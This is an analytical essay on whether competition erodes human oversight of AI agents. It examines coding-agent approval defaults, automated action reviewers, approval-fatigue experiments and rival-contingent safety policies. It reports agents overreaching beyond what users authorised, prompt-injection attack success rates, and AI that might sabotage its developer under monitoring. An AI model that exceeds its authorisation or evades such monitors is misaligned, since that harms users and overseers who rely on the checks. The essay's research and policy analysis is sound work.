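# Races to the bottom in AI oversight and minimum standards as a remedy

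## How competition can weaken human oversight, and what a minimum standard does

In a race to the bottom, rivals keep lowering a standard, each afraid of losing business to whoever lowers it first, until most of them are worse off than when they began. Lawyers and economists have long debated such races in company law, pollution control and labour law. Now that AI systems carry out work on their own, the same worry applies to human oversight, meaning a person's ability and duty to watch, approve, correct or stop what such a system does. Oversight costs money and slows the work, so a company that keeps it may lose customers to one that drops it. The usual proposal is a minimum standard, a binding rule that sets the least every company must do and leaves it free to do more.

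### AI agents and the people who oversee them

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out on other systems by running code, editing files, filling in web forms or moving money. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a language model that plans, joined to an "action layer" that executes the plan. The agent also decides how to do the job, so the user hands over some judgment along with the labour. Because the agent acts on other systems, its mistakes have direct effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments.

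Under the strictest form of oversight, an agent must stop before each command or file change and wait for a person to approve or reject it. The main drawback is delay, because the agent works much faster than a person can respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users of the company's coding agent who must approve every step cannot start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent worked nine times longer between interruptions once an automated check had replaced most of the prompts.

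In live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person follows its activity and steps in when something looks wrong. The cost is mostly wages, because each hour of agent work takes an hour of somebody's attention. The job is also hard to do well, because plans change while the agent runs and its activity log grows faster than anyone can read it.

Reviewing an AI system's work afterwards doesn't delay it, and a firm can choose to check only a sample, but the review comes too late to stop a payment. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read saved conversations between students and an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Agents produce far more to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering,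 which produced a log of 7,230 words. Reviewers who read such logs may still miss small errors that matter, as people checking a step-by-step display did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

The last form of oversight is the power to stop the system. A pause button is easy to install, but it does little for a user who cannot tell when to press it. Automatic kill switches have a related weakness. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, somebody has to specify in advance which events trigger the shutdown, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do damage that nobody foresaw. Timing also matters, because an agent that asks only after it has done something irreversible is offering "notification rather than control", in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

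Firms can trade some of these costs against each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. Under this rule, a firm whose queue exceeds the limit has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The number of reviewers it needs depends heavily on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so a firm using the first system would pay for about a third more reviewing to sell an equally dependable service.

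Oversight can also cost a company sales, a loss that is harder to count than wages. Buyers want an agent because it works alone, so every interruption makes it less valuable to them. Passi and Singh write that market incentives often reward "seamless completion over inspectable work". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that organisations will reduce what they oversee if approvals create a bottleneck. It recommends that the software hold back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and let the others run. Good engineering can therefore make oversight cheaper and weaken the motive for cutting it.

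### Less approval is not always less safety

Cutting oversight is not always a race to the bottom, because people who approve prompts all day stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. The company also still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that a firm makes its product more dangerous by dropping approval prompts.

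Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the overseer's job to address the same fatigue. Their proposals include fewer decisions in larger batches, enforced breaks, and errors planted in the agent's output to check whether the reviewer is still paying attention. They also warn that long reliance on agents erodes the skills an overseer needs, which would make human oversight less effective over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every action in a long task, and proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability.

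A small model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the trade-off precise. Let *a* be the share of actions an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors also feed into later steps that nobody reviews, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

and, where the result lies between 0 and 1, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is

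(c − h) / (2βh).

When β is 1.5 and the harm is a little under a third of the review cost, this comes to 0.78, so the firm should check about a fifth of the actions and let the rest through. A company that used to check everything and now checks a fifth saves money without making anyone worse off on balance.

That conclusion holds only if *h* includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. Suppose half of it falls on outsiders, which economists call a spillover, and the firm ignores that half. With the smaller figure, the formula gives an answer above 1, so the firm does best for itself by reviewing nothing, even though reviewing a fifth is still best for everyone together. A fall in oversight may therefore be sensible or damaging, and counting approval prompts cannot show which. The fall counts as a race to the bottom only once someone has shown the harm.

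### Races between firms and races between governments

Writers on AI policy use "race to the bottom" for two kinds of competition. In one, companies cut their own oversight to win customers, even though the law may not have changed. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some of these companies will cut corners for profit and leave society to deal with the consequences of unsafe products. It adds that voluntary codes will not stop them because nobody enforces those codes. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers largely judge agents on speed, accuracy and throughput. A pause for human approval mostly counts against an agent on those measures.

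In the other contest, governments compete for companies by loosening their laws. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe the theory that as firms become freer to move, governments weaken labour or environmental rules to keep or attract investment. Setting rules with a view to where firms will go is called regulatory competition. Vogel and Kagan also report that most scholars who looked for an international race of this kind found little sign of one. The cost of complying with environmental rules was modest for most firms, and American states with strict rules had no more trouble attracting investment than states with lax ones. They cite Spar and Yoffie, who expect pressure on national rules mainly where products or key inputs are interchangeable, differences between countries are large, and firms can move cheaply without abandoning much investment. A software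 company can probably move more easily than a steelworks, though it still has to sell where its customers are.

A national law can stop companies in one country from undercutting each other on oversight, but it may not stop a neighbouring government from attracting those companies with weaker rules.

A race between governments can also intensify a race between firms, or at least make one possible. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required, and the state threatened legal action, according to the broadcaster VOA. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, then welcomed the company with "open arms and wide open roads" and mocked California for "more regulation", Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. The cars left by truck one day after the San Francisco tests were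 shut down, wrote Kokalitcheva (2016) in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*.

A person in the driver's seat watched over each of Uber's self-driving test cars as it drove. Uber at first required two safety drivers per car but cut this to one in October 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Five months later, a test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, mainly blamed the operator's inattention. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, also lists Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing as contributing factors. The agency recommended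 that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

There is no evidence that Arizona's light rules, or pressure from rivals, made Uber remove the second person from its test cars. According to the NTSB, the company was also testing in San Francisco again by the time of the crash. But Arizona had given up a check that might have caught the weakness, and had advertised the lack of such checks as a reason for companies to come.

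### The Delaware effect and the California effect

The Delaware effect is competition between jurisdictions that pulls rules toward what regulated firms prefer. The name comes from American company law. A company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for incorporation revenue, and Delaware won with rules that suited managers.

The California effect is the opposite of a race to the bottom. A large market adopts a strict rule, and the rule spreads because firms that must meet it there find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, or because other governments copy it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also lobby for the strict rule at home, where it would burden competitors that have not. How well company law and car emissions fit the two labels is disputed.

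### Floors, ceilings and preemption

A minimum standard is often called a floor. It becomes a ceiling if it also sets the most a government may require, or if firms habitually do no more than comply with it.

In a federal system, the choice between a floor and a ceiling usually depends on preemption, the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher one's. Floor preemption displaces state law only where it is weaker than the federal rule, so states can still require more. Ceiling preemption displaces stricter state law as well. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, prefers to call this a "unitary federal choice", since it lets only one institution decide. Its defenders favor a single rule because manufacturers can plan around it. Buzbee replies that legislators and agencies often get rules wrong, fall under the influence of the industry they regulate, or fail to update what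 they wrote. States and courts can keep correcting such mistakes under a floor, whereas under a ceiling they have to wait for the one institution to act.

The federal government can also preempt state laws without setting a standard of its own. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism* that the moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025 would have displaced nearly all of those laws and replaced them "with nothing".

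A minimum standard can become a ceiling without a legislature intending it. Vogel and Kagan write that Delaware's floor "became a ceiling for other states". In their account, other states could legally have been stricter with managers but feared losing incorporations. Companies can also treat a legal minimum as a target, even if they used to exceed it, which is called compliance targeting. If the law requires one human check and a firm has been doing three, its finance department can cite the legal minimum to argue for fewer. Brookings hopes to avoid this with a scheme in which the market rewards companies for exceeding the baseline.

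### Four questions for every case

The cases in the following sections range from coding software to cargo ships. The same four questions apply to each.

1. **Was there a race?** A standard must have fallen because rivals lowered theirs, and the fall must have done harm. Steady standards do not quite rule a race out, since governments may hold back from stricter rules that their citizens want for fear of losing business. Vogel and Kagan discuss this as a "political drag effect" and concede that it is difficult to measure, because nobody can observe the law that would otherwise have passed.

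2. **Did the minimum bind the firms that mattered?** These are the firms that would otherwise undercut the rest. A rule that covers only companies already in compliance changes little, and so does one that nobody enforces.

3. **Did the race move elsewhere?** Firms may shift to a place, a type of company or an activity that the rule does not cover. A company that must keep a human approver can comply and still save money by sending that person more requests than anyone could read.

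4. **Did the minimum become a maximum?** The firms to look at here are the ones that did more than the law required before it passed. An average can hide what happened to them, because the worst firms may improve while the best slip back to the legal line.

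## Coding agents that stop asking for approval

Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and at first their agents usually asked before changing a file or running a command. In 2026 several sellers handed most of those approvals to a second AI system, which reads the agent's proposed action and either allows or blocks it. The user is interrupted only occasionally. Most of the evidence on whether this made the products safer comes from the sellers.

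### How the defaults changed

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before every file write and every command. On March 24, 2026, the company introduced auto mode, which sends risky-looking actions to an automated check instead. It began as a preview for Team customers and reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On August 14 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and on October 22 it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. In August Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anyone can switch back to prompts, and Claude Code switches back automatically after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

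Cursor, a rival code editor, had made its changes earlier. Cursor's *Run Modes* records that the company stopped offering "Ask Every Time" mode to new users on May 22 and released automated review as the recommended default on May 29. Another setting gives the same behaviour as "Ask Every Time". Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own remote machines, never ask for approval.

OpenAI did not go as far. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer where commands can do only limited damage, and needs approval only to step outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated reviewer that OpenAI released in April to give those approvals. As an illustration, the paper takes 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual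 approval and only three did with the reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the user is still the default reviewer and has to switch on automated review.

At Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, the new modes had no separate reviewer. In March GitHub (2026) added a chat command that approves everything in advance, and soon afterwards it previewed Autopilot, a mode in which agents approve their own actions. Microsoft announced in June that Autopilot was "enabled by default" (*Visual Studio Code 1.124*, 2026). This seems to mean the option is available to everyone, since users choose their starting permission level in a different setting.

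A coding agent with an automated check is a very different product from one with no check, although both need almost no human approvals. Cursor also sells a mode called Run Everything, which has no sandbox or reviewer.

### Users had already stopped looking

Many users had turned approvals off before any seller changed a default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so no automated reviewer took the place of these users' approval.

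Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were checking for safety problems. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks that need more steering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

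By August, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which is stronger evidence of careless clicking, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

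Independent studies support the suspicion of fatigue. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that knowing about past incidents was not associated with more careful approval, even after adjusting for how much people used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone approved actions without a close look more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These developers do oversee their agents, but they focus on the finished code, where mistakes are easier to see, and reviewing code cannot undo a command that has already deleted a database.

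*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users preferred the risk to answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These counts don't show how often either practice leads to accidents, but they suggest that some approvals fail because the prompt is uninformative, even when the user reads it carefully.

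### The test with 1,053 people

The strongest evidence for automated checking is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the check caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

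The automated check stopped 937 of the commands, and people caught only six of those it missed. Adding a similar human reviewer after the check would have raised the total to 943, a tiny gain for all the interruptions.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation for why people blocked so few overall, because even fresh testers let about five in six dangerous commands through. Perhaps the prompts were hard to understand, or the testers did not care much about files that weren't theirs.

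An engineer on a real project may also see at a glance that a command points at the wrong server. The experiment cannot show how much difference that makes. It tested only one form of oversight, a single yes-or-no prompt in the middle of other work. It did not compare the automated check with a person who reviews a plan, watches a live session or has no task other than approvals.

Anthropic has some data from real use, and they point in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often each mode leads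 to a flag.

The check's score also depends on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that outside researchers have also found that automated permission systems miss some overreach when requests are ambiguous. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already approve each action carefully.

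### Was it a race?

Companies are open about their commercial motive for letting agents skip approval. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The figure does not establish that auto mode caused the increase, because the adopters chose the mode themselves and may have been busier teams anyway. But a competitor whose agent keeps stopping for approval still has to respond to the figure when talking to customers. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a reviewer wrote that repeated approval stops "can get old real fast" after counting nine in one short test and thirteen in another.

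Anthropic introduced automated checks in March, OpenAI in April and Cursor in May. That timing also looks like rivals matching each other, but three companies hearing the same complaints from the same kind of customer would have moved at about the same time anyway. In their announcements, the companies cite fatigue and productivity. None gives a rival's move as the reason, though few companies would say so if it were. OpenAI left a person as the default reviewer, which is some evidence against a race, but weaker than it might be because the sandbox had already spared Codex users most of the interruptions.

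User preference explains part of the change, since so many people had switched approvals off unprompted. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and delivery deadlines as much as trust. If deadlines are the cause, competition still plays a part, but among the firms that use coding agents rather than among those that sell them. Sellers also encouraged the change. When a Cursor user complained that an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox had changed the global setting without proper consent, the company replied that it was "an intentional nudge" (Boudreaux, *Run mode not respected*).

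The effect of the new defaults depends on which users they moved. In March, Anthropic's engineers described auto mode as meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions altogether, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. Any check is an improvement for people who skip permissions. But the August default did not change the setting for anyone who had pinned one, and at most asked others who had chosen a default whether they wanted to switch. It mainly affected people who had never changed the approval prompts. Many of them were probably approving commands without reading them and are now safer. Those who read every command lost some oversight unless they switched back, and an average across all users would not show that loss.

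Sellers of coding agents compete on safety as well as speed. Anthropic paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well its agent and OpenAI's resisted malicious instructions planted in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its automated reviewer. Anthropic published the comparison in the announcement of its new default, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by then. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay for the comparison if it expected customers to care only about speed.

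Some customers want controls badly enough that sellers build them. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets a company's administrators stop employees from skipping permission prompts. In October, Cursor added a mode that requires approval before the agent reads files outside the current project. Both are evidence against the view that every seller keeps lowering the standard.

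Human approvals fell, and competition for customers was probably one reason, but nobody has shown that the switch to automated checks did harm on balance. The available comparisons suggest it did more good than harm for the typical user. The suspicion of a race to the bottom is stronger for modes that remove human approval without replacing it with another check.

Coding is also a relatively safe place to let agents act without approval, because programmers can test code and usually undo a bad edit, and much of the damage from a mistake falls on the firm that chose to skip approval. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. Mistakes do more harm to people outside the firm when its agents pay bills or handle medical records.

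Evidence on firms outside software is much thinner. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud. In it, the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, and the share allowing such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. These figures may be unreliable, because JumpCloud was advertising its own advice on controlling agents and Krishna's article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The independent survey of developers asked individuals at one point in time, so it can't confirm a trend among firms.

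### Agents built to run smoothly

Two groups of critics think the design of agents undermined the human check well before sellers replaced it. Passi and Singh argue that builders rely on the user to keep the agent safe without supplying the knowledge, visibility and control this requires. The user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they were in no position to prevent. Passi and Singh think smoother agents make this worse because their failures are harder to notice, and very reliable agents can make users complacent. They want builders to put friction back at chosen points, where a person can inspect the work and redirect it.

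Mitchell and colleagues trace their warning about eroding skills to a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves operators least prepared when they must rescue the system. Users of AI agents have the added difficulty of trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent that does it. The agent decides when to interrupt them and what to show them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which poor human judgments are fed back into training and shape later models.

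If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the experiment with 1,053 testers is less favorable to the sellers than it looks, because it compared a carefully engineered automated check with a badly designed human check from the same company. A prompt that appeared less often and stated the consequences plainly might have produced a much higher human score, but nobody has published that comparison. Their argument rests largely on research into older kinds of automation, with some early findings on AI agents. Even with a well-designed prompt, human reviewers might still do worse than software, which doesn't get tired.

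The argument also places the suspected race earlier, before sellers measured how well people supervised. Friction makes a product feel slower than its rivals, so each seller has a reason to leave it out. Little supervision may have remained by the time sellers measured it.

### What a rule would have done

A law requiring human approval of every agent action from the start of 2026 would have stopped sellers from competing on how rarely their agents ask for approval. It would also have been far stricter than the old practice. In OpenAI's example, such a rule raises the number of interruptions from 720 to 10,000. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, for agents in general, reviewing every small action would defeat the purpose of using one.

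Worse, the rule would have protected the form of oversight that did so badly in the experiment. Users would have clicked through the prompts faster, and firms could have complied on paper by hiring low-paid workers to click for the users. Minimum staffing rules in nursing homes have a similar problem. If the law had covered only agents on the user's own computer, sellers would have had a reason to move work to cloud agents that never ask for approval. Anthropic argued in February that mandatory approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its later experiment supports the argument, at least for ordinary users and ordinary prompts.

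A rule on results would instead require a seller to show that its safeguards work, whether people or software operate them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether oversight detects problems, how good the intervention is and whether the system recovers, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". If a rule had required safeguards to stop 80% of clearly dangerous commands, then on Anthropic's figures the automated check would have passed and the old human prompts would have failed by a wide margin. Such a rule could have forced the change of default, which a rule on approvals would have banned.

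Much would depend on who wrote the test. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of simulated cases in which an agent overreached and 99.3% in a set of simulated attacks. Anthropic used different cases, so a customer cannot tell from the published scores which check is better. The regulator would also have to decide whether to test the check or the whole product, because a product with no check could pass a test of the whole product. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off entirely, a lower rate than for Codex with its reviewer on.

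A seller could therefore satisfy a rule on results without ensuring that anyone can intervene. Legislators who want to preserve that ability, which is an aim of the European Union's duty of human oversight, would have to require it separately. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that firms show that the overseer can override the system, not merely that the procedure includes a reviewer. Planted errors could test whether a firm's own staff can do this on the firm's own projects, a setting in which the 1,053 testers never worked.

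## AI companies that tie their safety commitments to their rivals

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on the safeguards a dangerous model needs before they train or release it. These policies are largely voluntary, so a company can rewrite its policy when following it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tied safety commitments in their policies to what their competitors do.

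### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, did not depend on what anyone else did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and adequate safeguards were not ready.

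Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most on AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a malicious insider, up to the chief executive, could not use the system to cause a catastrophe, while for itself it promises ambitious security research, better logs and published risk reports.

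Anthropic's main reason for tying its safety commitments to its rivals is a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company's safeguards do little if another releases an equally dangerous model without them. If the careful company pauses, it loses its ability to do safety research while the others carry on, and the developer with the weakest protections sets the pace.

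This argument assumes that one company's pause would not slow its rivals much. That may be true of a company in third place, but it is less obvious for a leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader's pause would ease some of the pressure on its rivals.

Anthropic also writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected rivals to be careless, and did not point to any rival that had been. Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic's announcement (2026) adds that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cites a report by the research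 organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have faced the same testing and security problems.

This change removed the automatic consequence if Anthropic's safeguards fell short, but it is hard to say how much protection was lost. Anthropic had never defined most of the safeguards for its higher levels, and it says it will keep its existing protections against weapons misuse regardless of what others do. It also took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months.

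The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A personal defence by someone at Anthropic, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be right, but the defence also concedes that people easily got the impression that the commitment was binding. Rivals also have less reason to copy a promise if it lapses when they decline to do so.

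### What the appendix on competitors promises

Anthropic did retain some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The appendix covers three situations, and the last row below covers the remaining cases.

| Where competitors stand | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
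| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All those with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
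| At least one close competitor has weak or unproven safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a race to the bottom, where a promise would be most useful and hardest to keep. A careless competitor can also release Anthropic from the first promise by catching up. The standard of proof weakens the commitment further, because Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody is close behind, or "strong evidence" that everyone close behind is careful. Rivals keep their progress and precautions secret, so Anthropic will often have neither.

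If Anthropic goes ahead in the fourth situation, it still has to explain its decision. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by the risk from other developers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its risk report and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These requirements are real obstacles, but they are all internal to the company.

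Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2. Its appendix lists the same three situations. It also includes a statement, first added in April, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but nobody could enforce this statement of intent.

The definition of "highly capable" has changed more. In February, Anthropic set the trigger at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. It now asks whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or whether AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Since July, it has not counted the second test as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic made this change to detect runaway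 acceleration, which is a coherent aim, but it also means that a model could do an enormous amount of research without triggering the promises to delay.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

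The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit drops when the weakest competitor lowers its own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4. If the competitor later dropped to 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. Two companies that both followed this rule could not start this decline, because neither may lower its safeguards first, so a third company that has made no such promise would have to start it.

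Judging the added risk one company at a time is also less protective than it sounds. If five developers each relax a safeguard and raise the overall risk by 2%, each may reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the risk by about 10%.

The best feature of OpenAI's clause is the requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, which lets outsiders see when competition has lowered a standard and ask for the evidence. Anthropic's appendix contains no requirement as simple. However, Anthropic has promised to raise its standards to match careful competitors, while OpenAI's clause covers only how it responds to careless ones.

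### How much of this is human oversight?

Most of these commitments concern safeguards other than oversight. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example, are filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who may use a model without those filters, and security against theft of the model. None requires a person to watch or correct an AI agent at work.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing oversight where it covers AI systems that might sabotage the company developing them. For this risk, the industry list mentions code review, limits on what models may do inside the company, and monitoring of their behaviour. Anthropic itself promises to report on its monitoring and to work toward complete logs of critical development work. AI would search these logs for signs of trouble, so software would do much of the monitoring, as it already does in coding agents.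 OpenAI's clause applies to whatever safeguards its framework requires for a given danger, so it affects oversight only where those safeguards include monitoring.

A fall in these standards would therefore not prove that human oversight had fallen, but it would show how companies treat an expensive safeguard when they think a competitor may do without it.

### A separate document for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic now cover their legal duties and their own policies in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework separate. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose.

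There is an innocent explanation, which is that statutes define risks in their own terms. But California can also fine a large developer that fails to follow the framework it publishes under state law. The threat of a fine makes the promises in that framework more reliable, and it also gives the company's lawyers good reason to include only what the company is sure it will do and to keep anything more ambitious in a policy it can revise.

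This arrangement makes it possible to detect whether companies treat the law as a target or as a floor. If it is a target, their voluntary policies should shrink over several revisions until they add little to the legal document. Companies that treat it as a floor should keep promising and doing more than the law requires.

The early evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic turned firm commitments into public goals. It says its "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets borrow from the transparency rules it had promoted to legislators. But it also says it publishes much more detail than existing laws require, and it did not say it made the change because the law required less. One revision is too little evidence to settle the matter, and OpenAI's two documents have not coexisted for long.

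### Calls for common limits

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of the frontier companies, has 1,386 signatures and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement is about speed, but the same pressure makes safeguards harder to add because they take time.

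Amodei described three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), and Anthropic took only the first alone. Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei thought this would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

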